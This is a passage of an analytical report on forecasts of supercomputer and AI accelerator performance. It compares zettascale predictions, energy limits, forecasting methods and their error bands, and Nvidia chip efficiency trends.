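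In *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022), Koduri, who ran Intel's accelerated computing group, confirmed that Intel meant a zettaflop/s on a single machine in 64-bit arithmetic. He had split the gain into four factors: 16 from chip and system design, 2 from power and cooling, 3 from moving data more efficiently and 5 from manufacturing. Multiplied together, they give 480, which would take Aurora's planned 2 exaflop/s to just under a zettaflop/s.

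The factor of 5 for manufacturing looks far too high. In *INTEL LAYS OUT PATH TO ZETTASCALE*, Jeff McVeigh, also of Intel, told Sieslack that the company expected one coming process generation to improve performance per watt by 18% and the next by up to 15%. At 18% per generation, a fivefold gain would take almost ten generations. Koduri may have been counting denser chips too, but those do not solve a power problem. He also told Cutress that the existing way of building supercomputers might yield 10 times the performance, or 20 to 30 times with every available technology, so most of the plan depended on a redesign that Intel had not described.

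McVeigh's schedule had three phases: exascale in 2022 and 2023, a "pre-zetta" phase in 2024 and 2025, and zettascale between 2026 and 2028. The middle phase depended on Falcon Shores, a chip that would combine a processor and an accelerator. Intel dropped the combined design in 2023 and decided in January 2025 not to sell the chip. By then Koduri and Gelsinger had left the company.

### AMD's 500 megawatts

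Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave a more careful estimate at a chip conference in early 2023 by extending two trends, The Next Platform reported. Supercomputer speed had been doubling every 1.2 years and energy efficiency every 2.2 years. At those rates, reaching a thousand times Frontier's speed would take about 12 years, until around 2035. Efficiency would rise only about 41-fold in that time, to 2,140 gigaflops per watt, so the machine would need about 500 megawatts, roughly 24 times Frontier's 21. Su called that impractical and compared it to the output of a nuclear power plant.

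This constraint check reached a sound conclusion, but both trends have since fallen well short. If efficiency had kept doubling every 2.2 years, the best machines would now reach about 215 GF/W. The most efficient exascale machines reach little more than 60 GF/W, and at that lower figure a zettaflop machine would need about 16 gigawatts.

Growth in speed has slowed just as badly. According to The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*, the speed of the top machine doubled every 0.97 years between 2002 and 2009, and every 2.34 years after that. Extrapolating from LineShine at the slower rate gives a zettaflop/s around 2047. Using the growth rate between Frontier and LineShine, about 19% a year, gives the early 2060s. The 19% figure comes from only two machines, so the second date mostly shows how sensitive these forecasts are to the growth rate.

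| Stated | Source | Forecast | Assumed power | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | DeBenedictis | 0.77 zettaflop/s, no date | 3.3 MW | Nobody has built the technology at scale |
| 2018 | Liao and colleagues | 2–3 exaflop/s peak by 2025 | Not given | Right |
| 2018 | Liao and colleagues | 50–80 exaflop/s peak by 2030 | 60–100 MW, from their efficiency figure | Highest listed peak is 2.8 |
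| 2018 | Liao and colleagues | 1 zettaflop/s peak by 2035 | 100 MW | Efficiency about 100 times too low |
| 2021 | Intel | 1 zettaflop/s in 2027, later 2027–28 | Not given | Key chip cancelled |
| 2023 | Su (AMD), from The Next Platform | 1 zettaflop/s around 2035 | 500 MW | Efficiency less than a third of the trend |

### Why Kogge and Dally ruled out 2036

Frontier came 14 years after Roadrunner, and another 14 years leads to 2036. In 2022 Kogge and Dally concluded that reaching a zettaflop/s on Linpack by then was not feasible. A 64-bit arithmetic unit used about 10 picojoules per operation, and they thought this might fall to 2 or 3. At 10^21 operations per second, the arithmetic alone would still draw 2 to 3 gigawatts.

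They expected only a three- to fivefold saving because most of the old sources of improvement are used up. Supply voltage has stopped falling. Transistor gates may still shrink by a factor of three or more, but the wire spacing, which now determines how tightly circuits can be packed, probably won't improve much. Stacking circuits in layers might fit eight times as many into the same area, but it is expensive and saves little energy.

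Frontier uses 19 picojoules per operation in total, about half of it for things other than arithmetic. With the same split, the zettaflop machine would draw 4 to 6 gigawatts. Even if its memory and networks used no energy, it would still draw 2 to 3 gigawatts.

Arithmetic energy could fall further than they assumed. It fell about sevenfold between 2011, when Kogge put it at 70 picojoules per operation, and 2022, when it was 10. At that pace, an operation would take about 0.8 picojoules in 2036, and a zettascale machine would still need 0.8 gigawatts for arithmetic. The physical limit is much lower, since DeBenedictis's minimum for reliable signals works out at about 0.03 picojoules per operation. The barrier is therefore the conventional transistor at its present voltage, and a different kind of device could in theory get round it.

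The most important assumption is the number format. A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision and a 16-bit number has 11, so a 16-bit multiplication should take around a twentieth of the energy. For the same zettaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers would need about 0.1 gigawatts, which a large data centre can supply.

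"Not feasible" is also partly a judgement about money. At $1 million a year per megawatt, electricity for the arithmetic alone would cost $2 billion to $3 billion a year. AI companies are planning data centres of that size, but no government is likely to spend that much on a Linpack score. Kogge and Dally proposed aiming instead for a thousandfold gain on important applications, such as climate modelling and molecular simulation, in the same space. They proposed using specialised hardware, shorter numbers and AI, and cited a bioinformatics accelerator with a 15,000-fold gain. Dally works for Nvidia, which sells that kind of hardware, but the energy calculation does not depend on the proposal.

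### How AI systems already reach a zettaflop

Supercomputer owners, including Summit's, began quoting lower-precision speeds well before anyone claimed a zettaflop. In *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis*, Feldman (2018) doubted that the zettascale label would mean much by 2035, when machine learning might dominate supercomputers' work.

Vendors of AI systems now quote speeds in 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic, because neural networks tolerate rounding well. They then multiply one chip's theoretical maximum by the number of chips. This doesn't require running a program across the whole system, so the total doesn't account for the limits of memory and the network.

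In October 2025 Nvidia announced two machines for Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, with a combined 110,000 accelerators and 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance". That is 2.2 zettaflop/s, or 20 petaflop/s per accelerator, the highest rate Nvidia quotes for this generation. This rate applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The table converts the claim step by step, using the chip's approximate specifications.

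| How the speed is counted | Per accelerator (petaflop/s) | Both machines (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 20 | 2,200 |
| 4-bit, no skipping | 10 | 1,100 |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 275 |
| 64-bit peak | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Linpack, at 50–80% of peak | – | 2.2–3.5 |

On Linpack, the two machines together would be about as fast as LineShine or somewhat faster, but several hundred times slower than the headline figure implies. The 4-bit figure still has some use, because companies run language models in such formats.

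### What governments are planning

The published national plans are much more modest than the zettascale forecasts. According to The Next Platform, Argonne's planners had in mind a successor to Aurora eight times as powerful, to be installed by 2028 or 2029. At peak speed, that would be about 16 exaflop/s, well short of the 50 to 80 that Liao and colleagues expected for 2030. Rick Stevens of Argonne thought machines approaching half a zettaflop/s in low precision should be possible within two or three generations.

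Oak Ridge plans to replace Frontier with Discovery, due in 2028. It asked for three to five times Frontier's throughput. The Berkeley laboratory ordered its next machine, Doudna, with a goal of at least ten times its predecessor's performance on complete scientific workflows. In Japan, RIKEN is working with Fujitsu on FugakuNEXT, planned for around 2030, and The Next Platform reported in August 2025 that Nvidia would supply the accelerators. RIKEN is aiming for up to 100 times Fugaku's speed on applications within about 40 megawatts, partly by replacing some of the simulation with AI models. Europe's next large machine, Alice Recoque in France, is another exascale system.

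These buyers mostly set their goals in terms of real programs because Linpack predicts their performance poorly. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating the forces between quarks, a standard supercomputer job, takes between 0.36 and 1.36 bytes of data per operation, depending on the method. That is at least five times what Frontier's memory can supply at full speed, so these programs depend on reusing data in the caches.

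Application goals also count gains from better algorithms. In the 2005 tutorial, Keyes gave the example of Poisson's equation, which describes electric and gravitational fields, on a grid with n = 64 points in each direction. Between 1947 and 1984, mathematicians cut the number of operations needed to solve it from about n^7 to n^3, a factor of 16 million for this grid. Moore's law at 18 months per doubling gives the same factor over 36 years. Boyle and colleagues reported that algorithms had roughly matched hardware gains in their field over almost 40 years. A hundredfold gain on applications is therefore more plausible than a hundredfold gain on Linpack, but it is harder to check, because the result depends on which programs the laboratory chooses and how well it had tuned the old versions.

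Governments also have to compete with AI data centres for chips. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the record low number of new TOP500 systems in November 2026 to AI data centres taking up new hardware.

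## Which forecasting methods caught the slowdowns?

No method predicted both slowdowns. Forecasters who extended past trends completely missed the end of rising clock speeds, but their dates for the first exaflop machine were only about three years too early. The clearest early warnings about clock speeds came from engineers who calculated power or leakage, though most of them could not say when clock speeds would stop rising.

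The table compares six methods. "Years ahead" is the time from the forecast to the event. For clock speeds, the event is Intel giving up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in late 2004, and for exascale it is Frontier entering the TOP500 in May 2022. A false alarm is a warning of a limit that engineers then got past.

| Method | Case | Forecast | Years ahead | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Clocks | 10 GHz by about 2008 (*Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*) | 1 | 2.6 times too high | – |
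| Trend extrapolation | Exascale | September 2019, from a line fitted to 1993–2008 | 13 | 2.7 years too early | – |
| Consensus roadmap | Clocks | 11.5 GHz in 2010 (ITRS, 2001) | 3 | 3 times too high | The 100 nm wall, in part |
| Consensus roadmap | Exascale | 2018 (US laboratories, 2010) | 12 | 4 years too early | – |
| Constraint check | Clocks | Power trends impossible by 2010 (Borkar, 1999) | 5 | Right, but wrong about which trend would end | Dark silicon, in part |
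| Constraint check | Exascale | Late 2023 (reconstructed) | 9 | 1.5 years too late | Simon's gigawatt machine |
| Bottom-up estimate | Clocks | Deeper pipelines can at most double performance (Hrishikesh and colleagues, 2002) | 2 | Right, but ignored power | – |
| Bottom-up estimate | Exascale | 67 megawatts with 2015 technology (Kogge's panel, 2008) | 14 | Efficiency came 3 years late | Kogge's later 500 megawatts |
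| Physical limit | Clocks | Leakage troublesome after 2004 (Davari, 1995) | 9 | Date right, no forecast of clock speed | Several limits on shrinking |
| Physical limit | Exascale | 32–200 petaflop/s from 2 megawatts (DeBenedictis, 2005) | 17 | Right, but no date | – |
| Expert wager or survey | Clocks | 17% growth a year for five more years (2005 workshop) | Made a year late | 2 times too high | – |
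| Expert wager or survey | Exascale | None by November 2019 (Simon, 2013) | 9 | Right | Simon's doubts about efficiency |

The 2023 date was calculated in hindsight. Tianhe-2 reached 1.9 GF/W in 2013, and an exaflop machine that draws 20 megawatts needs 50 GF/W. If efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, the rate Lisa Su of AMD quoted in 2023, that improvement takes 10.4 years. Su's rate includes data from after 2013, which a forecaster that year could not have had, so the calculation makes the method look better than it should.

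### What each method can tell about timing

Extending a trend always produces a date, and the date can be nearly right even after the trend has broken. Frontier had only about a fifth of the speed on the fitted line for its date, but it was less than three years late because the line rose 89% a year. Clock speeds nearly stopped growing, and no desktop processor has yet reached the 10 GHz expected for 2008, so the error in that date is still growing.

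A roadmap is most reliable for the next few years, because suppliers have already started work on the technology it covers. The 2001 ITRS was nearly right about clock speeds for three years, but its forecasts for later years were far too high. The roadmap was meant to coordinate suppliers, so there was no reason for it to include an end date for progress.

A constraint check can give too early a date if engineers find more slack than it assumed. Borkar's growth rates implied that processors would become too hot for air cooling by about 2000, but designers saved enough power to keep raising clock speeds until 2004.

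Bottom-up estimates show what a machine built from a given generation of parts could do. The year it gets built depends on when those parts arrive and when a government pays for them. For exascale, Kogge's later, more detailed and careful analysis was much further off than the first estimate.

A forecaster who starts from a physical limit, such as a threshold voltage of about 0.2 volts, still has to estimate when chips will reach it. Dennard's scaling rule would have put that date a decade too early, but Davari and his co-authors used more realistic voltages and got the year right.

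Simon's bet settled only whether an exaflop machine would come before the end of 2019, not how late it would be. To make the bet, both sides had to agree on a benchmark, a speed and a date, which few of the other forecasts specified. The speakers who suggested in 2012 that the machine would arrive in 2022 were more accurate, but nobody recorded their estimates in a form that could be scored.

### An error band for a trend

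Extrapolating a trend is more useful if the forecaster knows how wrong such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this for the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer. They estimated the trend from five consecutive yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting date gave 6,391 forecasts.

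Their model is a random walk with drift, applied to the logarithm of the cost:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. An ordinary fitted line assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

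The forecast is the latest value plus μ for each year ahead. The variance of its error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year.

Real errors were larger than this, because a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. A parameter θ describes that tendency, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors best. The variance becomes

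K² × [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

which is nearly twice as large.

For example, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year over the previous 33 years, with K = 0.15. For a forecast of the 2030 price, τ is 17.

- The logarithm of the price changes by 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, which takes the price to 18% of its 2013 level, or 15 cents.
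- The term τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8.
- With θ = 0.63, the variance is 0.15² × 47.4 = 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03.
- A price as high as in 2013 would be 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 5%.

Farmer and Lafond give the same 5%. They also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to predict. K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, was on average 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

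### Would the band have covered 2022?

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on costs, so applying it to record-breaking supercomputers goes beyond what they tested. The TOP500's top November scores from 1993 to 2008 give 15 yearly changes. The natural logarithm of the top score rose by an average of 0.61 a year, a factor of 1.83, with a standard deviation of 0.52. The top score did not change in four of those years, and Japan's Earth Simulator raised it fivefold in 2002.

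Starting from Roadrunner's score, the central forecast reaches one exaflop/s in early 2020 and 5.4 exaflop/s in November 2022. For November 2022, τ is 14, so τ + τ²/m is 27.1 and the standard error is 0.52 × √27.1 = 2.7 in natural log units, even without θ. Frontier's score of 1.1 exaflop/s was only 0.6 standard errors below the central forecast, so the band would have included it.

The 95% band would also have covered almost any other date. The table gives the dates when the band's edges reach one exaflop/s, alongside those for an ordinary straight line fitted to the same scores.

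| Model fitted to 1993–2008 | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, θ = 0 | Early 2020 | 2014 to 2036 |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | Early 2020 | 2013 to 2052 |
| Straight line | September 2019 | Early 2018 to mid-2021 |

Frontier arrived about ten months after the latest date in the straight-line forecast's range. The unlisted Chinese machines that reportedly passed an exaflop/s in spring 2021 would have fallen just inside that range.

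The straight line and the random walk each fit one part of the history. From 1993 to 2014 the top machine's speed stayed within a factor of two of the fitted line, while a random walk with this much noise would typically stray more than sevenfold from its expected path in 15 years, so the random walk exaggerates the ordinary scatter. The straight line gets the scatter about right but doesn't allow the growth rate to change, as it did.

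Clock speeds give an even wider range. Intel's clocks rose from 33 MHz in 1990 to 2 GHz in 2002, or 0.34 a year in logarithms, for which the average relationship gives a K of 0.28. The forecast for 2010 is 31 GHz, close to Gelsinger's, with a 95% range from 1.6 to about 600 GHz, which includes the actual figure of 3.9 GHz. That range is too wide to design a processor around, but it would have shown how little confidence 20 to 30 GHz deserved.

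The published error bands are probably still too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster midway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. Even the remaining technologies improved somewhat more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but think that breaks are too rare and small to make forecasting useless.

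### Moore's law and Wright's law

Cumulative production may be a better variable to forecast from than time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two formulas and four others on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

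The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year and the cost falls by 10% a year, the cost falls by 24% with each doubling of production, and both laws describe the same curve. They differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

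Forecasters gain little by checking Moore's law against Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law would probably have missed the clock-speed stall as well, since the world kept making more processors every year. It might have given some warning about supercomputers, because the number of processors per machine began to grow more slowly in 2008, several years before the fastest machines fell behind their trend.

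### How past technology forecasts scored

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be up to three years off. The table leaves out two methods that had eight forecasts or fewer.

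| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |

The apparent advantage of quantitative trend analysis over expert forecasts depends on a few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, and half the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Without the NASA report, the success rate of trend analysis falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

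Mullins found that how far ahead a forecast looked had almost no effect on its success rate, which was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule probably explains part of this, since a 30-year forecast could be nine years off and still count as a success. An earlier study that applied the same rule to technology forecasts alone found a success rate of 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead and 14% beyond, so it remains unclear how much the length of a forecast matters.

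Under Mullins's rule, a forecast succeeds if its error is no more than 30% of its horizon. The line fitted to the TOP500 in 2008 succeeded, because its horizon of 10.8 years allows an error of 3.2 years and Frontier arrived 2.7 years later than the line predicted. The 2018 target that the US laboratories adopted in 2010 failed, because its eight-year horizon allows an error of only 2.4 years and Frontier missed the target by more than that.

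*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much better results for military forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about the technology of 2020, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The standard was looser than Mullins's, because a prediction counted as true if anyone in the world had demonstrated, sold or fielded the system by 2020, however early. The assessors also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention.

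Computing forecasts also did better than others in an older test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in those fields in 1967. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident, because they seem to have expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true.

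These high scores for computing are weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the slowdowns. One of the best-rated items on the 1967 list was the pervasive use of computers in business, which would have come true whether processors reached 4 GHz or 30 GHz. Most of the predictions were about whether something would exist, while the clock-speed and exascale forecasts depended on a rate of growth.

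### Trends that did not break

Clock speeds and exascale are famous because their trends broke, so looking only at them makes pessimists seem wiser than they were. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post written with Luke Muehlhauser for MIRI, covers four other trends besides clock speed:

- Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when the post appeared.
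- The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.
- The price of fast on-chip memory fell more slowly after 1990.
- Hard drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and then stayed fairly flat.

Rieber and Muehlhauser wanted to show that information technology does not always grow exponentially, so they had a reason to pick trends that slowed. The hard drive case shows that a trend can break for reasons that no engineer could calculate.

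Progress can also speed up. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues studied six long records of progress in storing, sending and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential rate in all six, and computing has tended to speed up over such long periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of tests like these, describes a comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and trend models predicted slower progress than occurred. The review also describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell within their error band.

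Forecasters of energy use made the same kind of error as the chip industry. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), most major studies of the previous 50 years overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000, because forecasters underestimated the importance of surprises.

### The dark silicon forecasts

After clock speeds stalled, the best-known pessimistic forecast concerned dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay off because the chip cannot power or cool all of it at once. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and four colleagues published projections in 2011 and an updated version two years later. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, combined three models:

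1. The first projected the speed, voltage and capacitance of transistors from the 45 nm generation of 2008 to an 8 nm generation expected in 2018. It had an optimistic version based on the ITRS and a cautious one based on Borkar's projections.
2. The second used measurements of 20 Intel and AMD processors to find the best performance that a core could reach for a given area or power.
3. The third searched 800 possible chip designs for the fastest one on each of 12 parallel programs, with chip size and power held constant.

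Going from 45 nm to 8 nm takes five generations, which gives 32 times as many transistors. In the cautious version, a core of unchanged design uses 0.22 of its old power at 8 nm, so a chip full of such cores would draw about 7 times as much power as before (32 × 0.22). With the more optimistic ITRS numbers, it would draw nearly four times as much. Designers can choose slower or simpler cores, but up to half the chip might still stay dark. The 12 programs would run 7.9 times as fast as in 2008 in the optimistic version and 3.7 times as fast in the cautious one, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled each generation.

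The limit on power was real. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, noted that supply voltage had fallen by only 30% over a decade in which the number of transistors grew tenfold. The cautious projections also predicted clock speed much better than the ITRS did. The fastest 45 nm chip in the data ran at 3.2 GHz. The cautious projections raised this to 4.3 GHz at 8 nm, while the ITRS projections raised it to 12.3 GHz. The fastest desktop chips of 2018 reached 5 GHz.

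Yet the number of cores kept growing. Intel's first 45 nm processors had up to four, mainstream server processors of 2020 had up to 64, and some now have more than a hundred. Chip makers increased both size and power by putting several smaller chips, called chiplets, into one package and letting server processors draw hundreds of watts. Semiconductor Engineering describes smaller chips and chiplets as cheaper and more efficient than a large chip with big parts switched off. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) had made the case against dark silicon in the same year as the first projections.

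More cores do not guarantee faster programs, though. In lecture slides, Hennessy (2020) dated the multicore era to 2005–2017 and attributed its end to power and Amdahl's law. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's work must run on one core, 64 cores make the program only 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The dark silicon forecast was therefore partly right, since Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues correctly described the pressure on designers but underestimated how far chip makers would go to relieve it.

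### How often the warnings came true

The table lists the main warnings from the history of chips and supercomputers.

| Warning | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gate insulators cannot get much thinner than 100 nm | About 1972 | False: they reached 1.2 nm |
| Printing chips with light will stop at about 1 micrometre | 1980s | False |
| Leakage will be troublesome after 2004 (Davari) | 1995 | Right |
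| Memory will stop programs getting faster within ten years (Wulf and McKee) | 1995 | Partly right |
| Power trends cannot continue to 2010 (Borkar) | 1999 | Right |
| Shrinking may stop at 100 nm (ITRS) | 1999 | Partly right: voltage stopped falling, shrinking went on |
| Transistors cannot shrink below 10 nm | By the early 2000s | False as a date for the end of progress |
| An exaflop machine may be out of reach for the foreseeable future (Kogge) | 2011 | False: it took 11 years |
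| Dark silicon may end the growth in cores | 2011 | Partly right |
| No exaflop machine before 2020 (Simon) | 2013 | Right |

Three of the ten warnings came true, three were partly right and four were false. The sample is small and far from random, since people tend to remember warnings that proved prophetic or silly. Even so, the kind of warning seems to matter. Of the five based mainly on power or leakage, three were right, one was partly right and one was false. None of the three that concerned only manufacturing limits on miniaturization came true. Warnings about power therefore deserved more weight than the industry's long record of false alarms suggested, but Kogge's error shows that even a careful power calculation can be far too pessimistic when designers are free to change the machine.

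## Can the growth of AI chip performance be extrapolated?

AI chips will probably keep improving, but more slowly than their headline figures have grown. Nvidia's fastest accelerator did about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. Much of that gain came from calculating with shorter numbers, which can't get much shorter. Without that change, energy efficiency grew by about 36% a year instead of 81%, and the newest chips fit the lower rate.

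### Trends up to 2026

The measured growth rate depends on which operations are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 180 accelerators, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's data centre chips, from the mid-2000s to 2025. In the table, the Nvidia rows come from that paper and the others from Epoch AI.

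| Quantity | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on machine learning | Leading AI chips since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 16-bit speed, including tensor cores | Nvidia data centre chips | 62% | 1.4 |
| 16-bit speed | AI chips of many makers | 36% | 2.3 |
| 64-bit speed | Nvidia data centre chips | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 |
| Bit-operations per dollar | AI chips sold since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 |
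| Operations per watt | Leading AI chips | 40% | 2.1 |

The two 16-bit rates differ largely because of tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. Nvidia added them in 2017 with the V100, which does about 31 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its ordinary circuits and about 120 on its tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because they argued that separating them understates the improvement. Epoch AI found that without tensor cores or shorter numbers, raw operations per second grew by only about 20% a year.

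The price-performance of AI chips has grown in spurts. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extended the trend in mid-2024 would have expected almost no growth.

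Shorter numbers add little to that estimate. A bit-operation count multiplies a chip's operations by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does four times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones scores the same with both. Prices affect the estimate more. Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's.

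Epoch AI's overview gives energy efficiency a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures do not match, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years takes only 29%. The 2.7 years is probably left over from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which gives it as the doubling time for graphics processors in general. Nvidia's specifications for its flagship chips give a rate closer to 29% than to 40%.

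| Accelerator | Announced | Rated power (watts) | 16-bit teraflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

Tensor cores explain the sixfold jump between the P100 and the V100. After that, efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic grew by about 28% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put one of Meta's own chips at up to 2.1 teraflop/s per watt, 50% more than the H100, so Nvidia was not always in the lead.

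Power per chip has started to rise quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated power of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled only about every 15 years, but that figure includes a long period in which power barely changed. The rated power of Nvidia's flagship chips rose from 300 watts in 2016 to 1,000 in 2024. Rubin, announced in January 2026, draws about 1,800 or 2,300 watts depending on its settings, according to the online encyclopedia AgentWiki.

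Buyers have accepted this because electricity costs them much less than the chips do. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, while the chip sold for $30,000.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Bill Dally, who designed the exaflop machine in the 2008 DARPA study, is now Nvidia's chief scientist. His Nvidia talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) broke down a thousandfold gain in speed over ten years, a trend called Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the account to the Blackwell chip, for a gain of about 5,000-fold in 12 years.

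The last column of the table applies the same method to the step from Blackwell to Rubin, using Nvidia's specifications. It measures the contribution of smaller transistors by the increase in the number of transistors on the chip, from 208 billion to 336 billion. This overstates their contribution, because extra transistors do not speed up a chip in proportion.

| Source of speed | 2012 to 2022 | 2012 to 2024 | Blackwell to Rubin |
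|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | 1 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | Part of the remainder |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| More silicon per package | – | 2 | 1 |
| Remainder | – | – | 2.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,800 | 2.5 |

Nvidia advertised Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026), Rubin delivers 50 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic when running models, with the help of a feature that compresses data. The factor of five compares this with Blackwell's 10 petaflop/s, which does not count skipped zeros. Blackwell reaches 20 petaflop/s when they are counted, so with both chips' shortcuts included, Rubin is 2.5 times as fast. When training models, Rubin reaches 35 petaflop/s, or 3.5 times Blackwell's speed.

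Rubin also draws 1.8 to 2.3 times as much power as Blackwell, which accounts for about half to two thirds of the 3.5-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Better efficiency accounts for the rest. The remaining gain in the table probably comes from giving more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic and running it harder.

### Which sources can repeat

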